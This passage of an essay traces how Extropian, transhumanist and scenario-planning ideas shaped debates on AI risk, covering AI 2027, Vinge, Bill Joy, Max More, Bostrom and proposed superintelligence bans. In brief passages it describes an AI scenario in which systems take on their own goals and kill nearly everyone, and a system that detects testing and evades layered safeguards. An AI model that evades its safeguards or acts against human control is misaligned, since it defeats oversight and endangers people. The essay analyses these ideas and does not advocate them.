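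The scheme works badly for human extinction, the subject that came to matter most to many of the Extropians. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so the ticket is worthless even to a buyer who is sure it will happen. Questions about distant decades are also difficult, because traders have to tie up their money until a judge can settle the claim. People therefore gave odds without betting on them. Yudkowsky estimated a 30% chance of survival in a 1999 forecast, and Bostrom put the chance of an existential disaster at 25% or more. The planners' complaint about false precision applies to both figures.

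Giving odds became a daily habit on LessWrong, where members learned from Yudkowsky's posts to treat beliefs as probabilities and revise them with Bayes' theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem multiplies a person's starting odds by how many times more likely the new evidence is under one idea than under the other. Suppose the government's testers think AI progress is equally likely to speed up or slow down, so their odds are 1 to 1. Then they see a result that they would expect three times as often if progress were speeding up, so their odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. A second, independent result that is twice as likely if progress is speeding up raises the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%. A scenario planner's list of early signs also helps people revise their expectations, but it doesn't specify how much each sign should change them.

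The route from the Extropians to AI safety is clear in this case, since it runs through Hanson's blog to LessWrong.

### How a good story raises the odds

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether scenarios improve people's judgement, and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In exercises on the futures of Canada and Japan, experts considered a few broad possibilities, such as Canada staying together or breaking up, then imagined how more specific versions of each might come about, giving odds as they went. The outcomes ruled one another out and covered everything that could happen, so the odds should have added up to 100%, but after the exercise they came to well over that. Each future seemed likelier because it had become easier to picture, and the experts didn't lower the odds of the others to compensate. The effect was strongest among the flexible thinkers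 Tetlock called foxes, who were normally his better forecasters but were more easily misled here because they were better at thinking up ways for things to happen.

Earlier experiments show how large such effects can be. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and on average put it at 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. They put it at 0.47% on average, more than three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

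The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, so adding a detail can never raise it. If "Locked Rooms" has a 30% chance, and the government takes over the leading company in one such future out of five, the chance of both is 6%. If one in four of those takeovers happens in 2028, the chance of the whole story is 1.5%. Readers will probably find this last version the most convincing, because it includes a company, a crisis and a date. A story with ten steps that are each 80% likely, given the ones before, has only an 11% chance of happening as told.

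Wack knew this, and although he otherwise refused to use probabilities, he used them to discredit a scenario he wanted Shell's managers to give up. In 1972 he showed them a future in which oil stayed plentiful, which he called the "three-miracles" scenario. The first miracle was that every oil-producing region would yield the reserves the scenario needed. Shell's own experts gave each region about a 30% chance. If there were four regions and their outcomes were independent, the chance of all succeeding would be less than 1%. The other two miracles were that the producing countries would sell as much as their customers wanted and that no war or accident would interrupt supply.

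### The planners' reply

Planners can object that Tetlock asked people for odds, which planners warn against, whereas they ask what a company would do if the story came true. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's method "has never really been about predicting the future". *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) goes further and recommends scenarios as a cure for narrow thinking and overconfidence. If a manager is 95% sure of one future, making the others seem more likely may be what that manager needs.

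Some evidence suggests that spelling out possibilities can improve people's estimates. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked people what share of deaths in the United States is due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of 92%. Whether spelling out possibilities helps seems to depend on what people were neglecting beforehand.

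Chermack and colleagues also describe a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where planners wrote scenarios in 2005 that took private spaceflight seriously. The centre's leaders rejected the scenarios in 2006 because they found private spaceflight unrealistic. The discussions continued, and the centre later moved towards partnerships with companies. One of the researchers had worked at NASA for more than thirty years, and the success of private rockets would surely have changed some minds anyway. But if the leaders had asked only for the most probable future, they would have kept planning for the one they already believed in.

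In the same issue of the journal, a study of 24 large Australian companies found that many treated the climate scenarios they had to publish as a "box-ticking" exercise, and that firms could easily pick favourable futures. So the reply holds when people use scenarios to question their plans, but not when they use them to advertise or when readers mistake one for a prediction. As a compromise, Tetlock and Peter Scoblic suggested in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) writing scenarios first and then asking forecasters many small, checkable questions about the early signs of each.

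### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tried to be both a scenario and a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland and two others. It follows an invented company called OpenBrain almost month by month. By March 2027 the company's AI can outperform the best human programmers. It then speeds up OpenBrain's own research until the systems are far more capable than people and have goals of their own. In the autumn of 2027 the company and the government have to choose between racing China and slowing down. Racing ends with the AI killing nearly everyone in 2030, while slowing down leaves superintelligence under the control of a small group of people.

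*AI 2027* came with separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, security and the goals of AI systems. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had also run role-playing exercises of the kind RAND used in Kahn's day. The work resembles GBN's, but this is only a resemblance. GBN's four stories were meant to cover the main uncertainties, whereas *AI 2027* follows a single line of events for more than two years, then splits into two branches that differ in what people decide to do, with the technology arriving on schedule in both.

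Defenders of "AI 2027" rightly point out that a specific story is easier to check than a vague one, and "The Long Boom" lacked that specificity. But the dates also made "AI 2027" easy to mistake for a prediction that the world would end on a particular day. Its authors had chosen a year they thought especially likely and said at publication that their median dates were somewhat later, but readers mostly remembered 2027.

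The exact sequence of events in the scenario has almost no chance of happening, because each added detail makes it less likely. This is a poor objection to the scenario, since nobody involved thought otherwise and many other sequences could lead to the same general kind of ending. The useful question is how likely that kind of ending is.

Other objections are more serious. In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal criticised the timelines forecast in detail. In one version of the model, the length of task that AI can handle keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes four and a half months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The model's forecast was therefore about the same whether AI could currently handle tasks of an hour or of a few seconds. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. Vitalik Buterin, the founder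 of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objected to the story's ending. He thought that a world with such powerful technology would also have much better defences against engineered diseases, but the story left those defences mostly unchanged.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*, and that he now tended to say "around 2030". At the end of that year his group published a new model, in which fully automated programming arrived several years later than in the old one. The group also graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the pace in the scenario.

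The comparison looks closer after 2026. In the story, AI makes OpenBrain's research 50% faster by early 2026. METR's rough estimate of a twofold speedup at Anthropic, mostly due to AI, measures something different, but it suggests that people who dismissed the story in late 2025 did so too early. The story's central claim, that such a speedup soon compounds and takes AI far beyond human control, remains untested.

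### O'Reilly's two futures

The older method is still in use. Tim O'Reilly's technology publishing company, O'Reilly, applied it to AI in 2026 and beyond, in an article with two scenarios. In one, AI is an "economic singularity" that can do most mental work within the decade. In the other, it is a "normal technology", an idea the article credits to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and takes decades to spread. The article lists signs to watch for and ten "what if" questions, including ones about a market crash, a shortage of electricity and a major security failure, with a robust strategy for each. For a crash, the strategy is for a company to charge what its service costs, because a product that only makes sense while investors subsidise the computing will be in trouble.

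O'Reilly credits the method to a workshop with Lawrence Wilkinson "decades ago" on the future of the company's business. Wilkinson was one of GBN's five founders, but O'Reilly never mentions GBN. This acknowledged debt to Wilkinson is a stronger link to the firm than any *AI 2027* has. However, O'Reilly uses the method to advise businesses, and almost no part of that advice concerns the danger of losing control of AI.

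The article has no numerical odds. Despite its refusal to predict, O'Reilly expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two scenarios and bets that doubts about OpenAI's finances will burst the bubble. One section is headed "Always Update Your Priors", a phrase that would fit on LessWrong.

One of the signs shows why the missing numbers matter. O'Reilly thought Anthropic would probably reach the stock market before OpenAI, and called that order a very strong signal that AI is a normal technology, because it would reward the company with the more ordinary business plan. Anthropic went public in November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. But investors who expected an economic singularity would also have rushed to buy the shares. If a sign is about equally likely in both futures, it should hardly change anyone's mind, and writing down even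 rough odds beforehand would have made that obvious.

### Forecasting AI in 2026

Forecasters still disagree widely about when AI will overtake people. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens by 2100. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, said 2047. Kokotajlo's "around 2030" concerned a different milestone, but that can't account for the whole gap of nearly two decades.

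The superforecasters' record deserves some weight, but they earned it mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. Tetlock found that experts' accuracy on political questions fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Nobody has a record on questions like this one, and the panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's advances in mathematics. On the other side, Kokotajlo's group has had to move its dates at least once, and people who spend all their time on one scenario are susceptible to the effect Tetlock measured.

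AI systems have meanwhile become good at forecasting. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions that the forecasting site Metaculus asked between May and August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the spring of 2025 they had led by 20. Hanson wanted markets because few people had time or incentive to estimate the odds of every interesting claim, and AI systems can now do that cheaply for thousands of short-range questions. That makes Scoblic and Tetlock's compromise much more practical, since a planner could have an AI system put odds on every early sign in all four stories and update them each morning.

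## Whether a technology can be stopped, and by whom

People who write scenarios or forecasts about advanced AI mostly ask when it will arrive and what it will do, and assume that somebody will keep building it. In the 1990s circles, Vinge made the best-known argument for that assumption, that competition would lead people to build it despite any ban. In 2000 Bill Joy, a member of GBN's outside network, proposed in *Wired* giving up some technologies altogether. His critics set out most of the positions people still take on AI.

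### Vinge's argument, step by step

In 1993 Vinge asked whether people could avoid the singularity and answered in a few sentences. With the steps spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Machines more intelligent than people are possible.
2. Every advance in automation on the way to them gives its owner an advantage over rivals, which may be economic, military or "even artistic".
3. The advantage is so attractive that some rival will always take it, whatever the law says.
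4. A ban therefore only changes who gets there first.
5. So if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the danger and is "in deadly fear of it".

The third step is the one to doubt, because how attractive the prize is depends on how dangerous it is. Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to build a superintelligence. Being ahead is worth 10 points, being behind costs 10, and a catastrophe costs both of them 100. To keep things simple, the risk of catastrophe is the same whether one country builds or both do. The numbers are invented, but they show how the choice works. Each figure is what one country can expect:

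| Who builds | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country | +4.5 | −12 |
| Only the rival | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both | −5 | −20 |

At a 5% risk, each country does better by building, whatever its rival does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had, which is Vinge's conclusion. At a 20% risk, a country does better by building only if its rival is building too, so two countries will both stop if each can be sure the other will. The incentive changes at a risk of one in eleven, or about 9%. Deadly fear therefore makes a difference if the countries can check on each other. If they can't, each one's belief that the race is unavoidable is enough to start it.

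Vinge could fairly reply that many groups are competing and that they disagree about the risk. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. If ten groups could each act alone, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that going ahead is safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. An agreement among the cautious groups does not restrain the most confident one, so somebody has to be able to stop that group.

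### Order with nobody in charge

The Extropians had a different reason for leaving technology alone, their principle of spontaneous order. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist who disliked their politics, traces the principle to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) describes their belief that markets without a state produce a free and dynamic order, while the state erodes it. Extropy magazine ran an essay by More called "Order Without Orderers", and another on law produced by private firms. In a poll of the list early in 2002, 56% of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists.

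Vinge argued that competition would make the technology impossible to steer, and the prospect worried him. Spontaneous order is the idea that the results of competition tend to be good, which would make steering unnecessary. It is easy to hold both views. Hughes thought the singularity appealed to libertarians partly because nobody had to organise anything to bring it about.

More himself moved away from this position. In his commentary on the third version of the Principles, he argued for a consistent rule of law and called freedom without responsibility "an adolescent's demand for license". In 2001 his wife, the artist Natasha Vita-More, announced a Progress Action Coalition to defend new technologies against "neo-Luddites" such as Joy and Greenpeace. The Extropians seem to have suspected that politics could stop some technologies, since otherwise they would have had little need for a political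 action committee.

*Wired* shared their distrust of government. *That old WIRED ideology* compares three of the magazine's interviews from around 1994, which touched on a failed $33 billion merger between the cable company TCI and the telephone company Bell Atlantic. *Wired* presented TCI's John Malone as Mad Max and Bell Atlantic's Ray Smith as Conan the Barbarian, but its first question to Reed Hundt, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, was "Why are you so unpopular?" Malone blamed regulators for the failure and joked that the internet would come sooner if somebody shot Hundt. Smith, more soberly, said that Malone's remarks about cutting dividends had hurt Bell Atlantic's share price and that an order to lower cable prices had hurt Malone's cash flow.

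Karpf notes that *Wired* never considered whether lower cable bills might be good for customers. Smith had boasted that Philadelphia alone had four cable companies, but when Karpf lived there a decade later, Comcast was the only one. Three interviews picked by a critic can't represent a whole magazine, and *Wired* did later publish Joy's essay. But its readers would have come to that essay with little practice in thinking of regulation as anything but an obstacle.

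### "The Californian Ideology"

Barbrook and Cameron, two media theorists at the University of Westminster in London, gave this outlook its lasting name in *The Californian Ideology* (1995). They described a blend of hippie freedom and free-market economics, held together by technological determinism, the belief that technology decides how society will turn out. People who expected computers to bring down big business and people who expected them to bring down big government could both believe in it, because neither group had to act to bring the change about. The essay mentioned the Extropians as a "cult" whose philosophy European artists and academics were eagerly copying.

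Barbrook and Cameron's best evidence was historical. The British government paid £17,470 towards Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, a fortune in 1834. IBM built its first programmable digital computer after the US Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. For about twenty years the internet depended almost completely on federal money, and hobbyists wrote many of its key programs for free. When Japanese firms threatened them, Californian chip makers who believed in free markets joined a cartel backed by the government. Barbrook and Cameron also described Minitel, the French network of 1981. The state telephone company gave terminals to people who would do without a paper directory, and millions were soon booking tickets and arguing about politics online. If governments had steered computing all along, people could openly choose its future direction.

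Louis Rossetto, *Wired*'s founding editor, replied in *Mute*, the London magazine that had published the essay. According to an archived copy of Wikipedia's article *The Californian Ideology*, he accused Barbrook and Cameron of "a profound ignorance of economics". Gary Kamiya of *Salon* accepted their main points but thought it ludicrous to connect high-tech libertarianism with racism. In an interview published in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (Schneider, 2023), Barbrook recalled that Rossetto was most annoyed by the essay's mockery of Thomas Jefferson. *Wired* admired Jefferson's ideal of free citizens, while the essay dwelt on his ownership of slaves.

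Barbrook also told Schneider that he and Cameron had done no research in the Bay Area for the essay, working instead from books, magazines and the internet. They wanted to explain why the master's course they were setting up would not copy the West Coast. The essay is therefore good evidence of what *Wired* printed but weaker evidence of what Californian engineers believed.

The history of public funding in "The Californian Ideology" holds up well, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Barbrook and Cameron drew. A government that can start a technology can't necessarily stop it. American taxpayers paid for the early internet, but within a few years of its opening to business, no government could have withdrawn it. The French state built a successful network, Minitel, and did close it, but only in 2012, after the internet had taken its users.

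### Joy's case for giving things up

Joy's worry began in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when Ray Kurzweil joined him and the philosopher John Searle and said that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Joy, who had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, respected Kurzweil as an inventor and could not easily dismiss the claim. He then read a passage in Kurzweil's new book about people drifting into dependence on machines until they could no longer switch them off. He found it persuasive before he learned, on the next page, that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had maimed one of Joy's friends with a bomb.

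Joy was an insider in these circles, arguing with his friends. He spoke at Foresight's first nanotechnology conference in 1989, and he later took his fears to Danny Hillis, who told him over dinner that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

As Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, set it out, the argument had five parts:

1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics can all produce things that copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, but a replicator spreads.
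2. They need knowledge more than rare materials or big factories, so small groups or single people could use them to kill on a huge scale.
3. Companies are developing them for profit, which makes them much harder to contain than weapons research in government laboratories.
4. Defences will come too late and may be just as dangerous. An artificial immune system for the planet, like the one Drexler had suggested, might attack the living world by mistake.
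5. The only realistic choice left is relinquishment, which means limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy disagreed with Vinge about why people keep developing dangerous technologies. The physicists at Los Alamos started work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one, and Joy thought they continued after Germany surrendered because the project had built up too much momentum. In 2000 there was no such enemy, and he blamed continued development on habit, money and the "competitive need to know", which people can in principle decide to resist.

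Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally and without conditions, because they would be expensive to invent and cheap for terrorists to copy. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed. Joy expected that monitoring commercial laboratories would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. He thought scientists would also have to take something like a doctor's oath and be ready to expose colleagues who broke it.

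The precedent is less comforting than Joy made it sound. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret programme, which had been public knowledge for years by the time Joy wrote. Someone else did go ahead, as Vinge's argument would predict. But the programme gave the Soviet Union no visible advantage, and the United States lost nothing by not having biological weapons. A country can give up a technology that is nearly useless to its owner even if others cheat. Robotics and genetic engineering, the technologies that worried Joy, are harder to give up because they are extremely useful.

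He was also wrong about some dates. He thought assemblers, Drexler's molecular machines, would quite likely be possible within twenty years, but they weren't.

### More's reply and the Proactionary Principle

More replied within weeks. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment both unworkable and "ethically appalling".

More's practical objection was close to Vinge's. He thought six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offer medicine, wealth and military power, and that a partial ban would disarm only the responsible. He concluded that open societies should develop these technologies faster, so that they would have the best defences when an attack or accident came. He did accept that careful developers could give up particular designs, such as the free-living replicators that Foresight's Guidelines ruled out. On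 AI, he wanted people to merge with the new intelligence step by step, borrowing the business slogan "embrace and extend". It was an unlucky choice, since Microsoft's critics in the antitrust trial of the time had used that phrase to describe how the company got rid of its rivals.

More's ethical objection was that stopping research would mean accepting the deaths that occurred in the meantime. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that hardly anyone protests because it happens one person at a time. He also wrote that he found "mere survival" inadequate as a goal. Even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances, he would not necessarily choose it, because he valued the search for knowledge and the drive to overcome limits more than survival. Better evidence about risk could settle much of his disagreement with Joy, but not this difference in values.

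In 2004, More developed these ideas into the Proactionary Principle, a response to the precautionary principle that many environmentalists favoured. Under a common version of the precautionary principle, people should act against a possible harm before the evidence is complete, and anyone introducing something new must show that it is safe. More wanted those proposing a restriction to bear the burden of proof. He thought they should count both the benefits and the harms that a restriction would prevent, rely on science instead of popular fear, keep their measures proportionate, and deal with known threats to health before hypothetical ones.

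Each of these is reasonable advice for most inventions. Regulators do tend to count the people a new drug harms more carefully than the people who die waiting for it. The principle works because societies can try something, see what goes wrong and fix it. It gives poor guidance for a technology whose first serious failure might be impossible to recover from, and the rule about putting known threats first would always rank such a danger below familiar ones. More and the people who fear AI disagree mainly about whether advanced AI is that kind of technology.

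### Society as a brake

John Seely Brown, who had led the research centre Xerox PARC, and the historian Paul Duguid gave a calmer reply in *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001). They accused both optimists and pessimists of tunnel vision, because both look at a technology in isolation, project its trend into the future, and then decide whether they like the result. In 1940 the Caltech physicist R. M. Langer promised typewriter-sized nuclear plants that would power cars. In 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Cost, protest, regulation and technical problems had all slowed the spread of nuclear power.

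Their best example was genetically modified food. In the late 1990s both its supporters and its opponents thought nobody could hold it back, but within a few years European regulators, Indian protesters and worried shoppers had held it back. The biotechnology firm Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn, approved only for animal feed, was found in human food.

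Brown and Duguid thought that Joy saw the danger but overlooked the ways people could restrain it. Self-copying things depend on their environment, which people can change, as they did with sanitation and quarantine. When old institutions fail, people invent new ones. Americans in the early twentieth century responded to industrial upheaval with antitrust law, the Red Cross and dozens of other institutions, and new regulators followed in the atomic age. Brown and Duguid hoped that Joy's warning would prompt people to act and so help prevent what he feared. They also warned that exaggerating threats does harm. British politicians used Thomas Malthus's calculation that population would outrun food to justify cruel laws about the poor.

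This reply has two weaknesses. First, Brown and Duguid showed that society can stop a technology, but not that it will stop the right ones. Golden rice, which Joy thought was probably a good thing, contains a source of vitamin A for children who don't get enough. It met the same resistance as StarLink, and in 2024 a court in the Philippines revoked the permit to grow it. Second, they weren't worried about robots because they thought the machines were so limited. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They doubted that robots could threaten society until they could enter a debate, design a lab or survive a committee meeting, and AI systems now do versions of all three.

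Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had earlier described AI as a "normal technology", defend a similar view without this second weakness in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published with Rishi Bommasani on 10 November 2026. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They want reformed institutions and a society better able to absorb shocks. Nothing suggests that the idea came from Brown and Duguid, and scholars of technology had long held that society and machines shape each other. But this version of the argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on AI's abilities remaining limited. It does depend on people continuing to decide where AI is used. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would offer little protection against a system that could act without anyone adopting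 it.

### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom proposed a middle course in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought people could probably not prevent a technology with large commercial value from ever being developed, but they could affect which technologies came first. Under differential technological development, governments, funders and researchers slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Vaccines and sensors should come before engineered germs become easy to make, and defences against nanotechnology before many countries have the weapons. He also suggested that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, the order Yudkowsky had been racing to achieve, because superintelligence could help with the dangers of nanotechnology but nanotechnology could not help with the dangers of superintelligence.

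The proposal accepts part of Vinge's argument but still leaves people a way to affect the outcome. Delaying a weapon by three years helps a great deal if the defence against it is ready in two.

The main objection is that people can't reliably tell the two kinds of technology apart in advance. A laboratory that studies how viruses evade vaccines also learns something about how to make them do it. In AI, researchers concerned with safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they prefer. The researchers wanted a way to teach machines goals that nobody could write down. The method also turned erratic text predictors into pleasant assistants, which made ChatGPT possible as a product and probably sped up the whole industry. A second problem is that a grant is enough to speed up a technology, while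 slowing one down takes agreement or force, so in practice people tend to carry out only the part of Bostrom's plan that involves speeding things up.

The idea has had a revival. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues, including Sandberg, published a paper on it that sorted protective technologies into those that make a dangerous technology safer, those that defend against it, and those that replace it with something less risky. Sandberg had argued about shields on the Extropians' list a quarter of a century earlier, so he directly links that list to the paper. Vitalik Buterin's 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" gave the approach a slogan, d/acc, in which the d stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic. Buterin wanted faster work on technologies such as air filtration, vaccines and secure software, which protect people without giving anyone power over them.

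In January 2025, however, Buterin argued that if milder measures such as legal liability were not enough, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two, using chips that would need regular permission to keep running. He had started with the easier half of Bostrom's proposal, speeding up protective technologies, but now thought it might also be necessary to slow dangerous ones.

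### Three ideas of who steers

These quarrels were partly about who makes history. The political theorist Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, finds three kinds of future in mostly American transhumanist writing since the 1960s, each with its own idea of how change comes about:

- In Promethean futures, free individuals use technology to remake themselves.
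- In spontaneous futures, markets bring together knowledge that no single person has, and order emerges.
- In scalar futures, someone adds up everyone's interests over the very long term and acts on the total.

More's remarks on "mere survival" fit the Promethean kind, and his magazine's essays on law without a state fit the spontaneous kind. Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in space seem to fit the scalar kind. Taillandier sees all three kinds as versions of liberalism after the Second World War, a reading that makes us somewhat less likely to treat the Extropians as having a single doctrine.

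The typology also helps explain why later arguments about AI became so bitter. Someone who judges outcomes by their total value will accept controls on individuals if the total is large enough. A Promethean thinks the same controls destroy what is worth saving, and a believer in spontaneous order doubts that anybody could know enough to run them. All three could agree in 1997 that the future would be enormous because they did not yet have to decide who would be allowed to build it.

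### The reunion of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online to debate AI. The fullest written account is in Mindplex. Its writer supports rapid AI development, missed the live event and worked from an edited video, so the account may make Yudkowsky's arguments seem cruder than they were.

Yudkowsky wanted a global treaty against building superintelligence, under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. He would count the policy as a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, proposes rules stricter than most arms control. International monitors would watch every large collection of AI chips, and the legal limit for an unmonitored collection might be as low as eight of the best chips of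 2024. Publishing research on more efficient ways to train AI would also become illegal.

The others answered with layers of safeguards, which they compared to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a danger gets through only where the holes line up. They also hoped for a "technological immune system" that would include vaccines and "lawyer bots". Max More stressed what people would lose without advanced AI, which he thought might end ageing. He had made the same point to Joy in 2000.

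Layered safeguards work well when they fail for separate reasons. If four safeguards each catch 90% of dangerous systems independently, one in 10,000 gets past them all. But if one dangerous system in a hundred can defeat all four at once, perhaps because it knows when people are testing it, then about one in a hundred gets through, however good the separate layers are. Yudkowsky worries about a system that would look for the holes in its safeguards, whereas the Swiss cheese model comes from the study of accidents, where the holes line up without anyone intending it.

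The harm from delay can be estimated too. Roughly 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or about 0.75%. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would then be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year delay would be worth it if it cut the risk from 20% to 10%, but clearly not if it cut it from 2% to 1%. More's concern for the dying is therefore compatible with a long pause. To oppose one on those grounds, he must also believe that the risk is small or that waiting would do little to reduce it.

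Enforcement is easier in one way than Joy expected. He feared technologies that need only knowledge, but so far the most capable AI systems have needed huge data centres full of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. A treaty could start by limiting the number of chips people can use. But each improvement in training methods lets people do more with fewer chips, so the legal limit would have to keep falling. For that reason, Yudkowsky and Soares propose restricting research itself, as Joy did a quarter of a century earlier, though they would also use air strikes for enforcement.

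Their title is also an answer to Vinge. If everyone dies no matter who builds it, nobody gains by building it first and nobody has a reason to cheat. This is the far end of the scale in the table of the two countries, where stopping is best as long as the rival stops too. A treaty could work among governments that believe the title's claim, but it would be much harder to keep among those that put the risk at 5%, which are the ones it would most need to bind.

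### Racing to be the careful one

People in AI safety disagree about Vinge's premise that the technology can't be stopped, but those who went on to build AI largely kept it. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". Since it was going to happen anyway, he preferred that somebody other than Google do it first. OpenAI began in December 2015, and the email later became public during Musk's lawsuit against the company. Anthropic describes its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier.

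This reasoning is very close to Vinge's fourth step, but it adds that because a ban only lets someone else get there first, a good person should get there first instead. The likeness doesn't show that Altman got the idea from Vinge, since physicists had reasoned the same way about Germany in 1939. Yudkowsky, with his race against nanotechnology, is the clearer case of the idea being passed on within the 1990s circles.

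Eliezer Yudkowsky is also the clearest example of someone who changed position. The institute he founded to build superintelligent AI now campaigns to ban it. Others have called for more limited restrictions. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no major laboratory paused.

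The case for being the careful competitor has some merit. A company at the frontier can test the most capable systems, hire the people who know how to make them safer, and tell governments what is coming. If the race would go on at the same speed without it, joining does little harm and may help. But joining changes the race. Google's purchase of DeepMind helped prompt the founding of OpenAI, and some OpenAI researchers later left to found Anthropic. In March 2023 Musk signed the letter asking for a pause, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

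## Who was in the room, and what was left out

People who want to build superintelligence carefully and people who want to ban it have often read the same books. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out that the "doomer" canon inspired Altman to found OpenAI and also inspired some of his fiercest opponents. Most of that canon goes back to a few authors, several of whom knew one another from the Extropians' list. Critics have complained since the 1990s that these circles were too male, too white and too comfortable to notice much of what mattered.

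### Counting the members

In 1994 Garreau counted 15 women among the 90 core members of GBN's network, along with one Black member, one Latino and one Asian. Those three minority members made up 3% of the network, at a time when nearly a quarter of Americans were Black, Latino or Asian. Much of this imbalance probably arose because GBN's five founders, all men, invited people they already knew or admired. It mattered more than it would have at an ordinary consultancy, because clients were paying GBN to introduce them to unfamiliar points of view.

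In early 2001, the Extropians argued about how many of them were women. Amara Graps, a regular on their mailing list, guessed 20% to 30%. E. Shaun Russell, writing from an Extropy Institute address, replied that the figure was 12.6%. Graps had noticed that about a third of the people at the conferences were women and did not think most of them had come as somebody's partner. Another member suspected that many had come to indulge a partner's eccentric interests. This member also wondered whether all radical movements attract more men, and reported that men outnumbered women five to one in a directory of scholars who followed Ayn Rand. A third member, who had talked to some of the women, thought that some came out of strong interest and others because of a partner, and suggested a one-page survey at the next conference.

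Later groups did run surveys, although only volunteers answered them:

| Group | Year | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| GBN's outside network | 1994 | 17% |
| Extropians, by Russell's figure | 2001 | 12.6% |
| LessWrong users | 2011 | 8% |
| LessWrong users | 2023 | 15% |
| Effective altruists | 2024 | 26% |
| Alignment researchers | 2024 | about 10% |

In *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the software company AE Studio reports almost nine men for every woman among about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. Three-quarters of the effective altruists who answered their movement's 2024 survey were white. Four of the about 550 LessWrong users surveyed in 2023 were Black.

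The newest arrivals are more mixed by gender. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS, a programme that pairs beginners in AI safety with experienced researchers, had 12 male mentors for every female mentor, but only four male trainees for every female trainee. Among applicants, the ratio fell from 4.6 men per woman that winter to 2.6 the following summer.

Who joins a field matters if different people would choose different research. AE Studio found that male and female alignment researchers disagreed about some of the field's basic aims and about whether the work requires an engineering background. The sample included at most about a dozen women, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to look at what these groups wrote and what they left out.

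### A complaint from inside the network

Jaron Lanier, the virtual-reality pioneer, was a member of GBN and one of the first to complain. In *Getting Deeper into the Topspin*, a 1990s web essay that expanded on an editorial for the music magazine *SPIN*, he contrasted "Extropians" with "stewards". He used "Extropians" much more broadly than the club did. His examples included *Wired*, Kevin Kelly, Hillis, Drexler, Foresight and the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, with Ayn Rand as great-grandmother.

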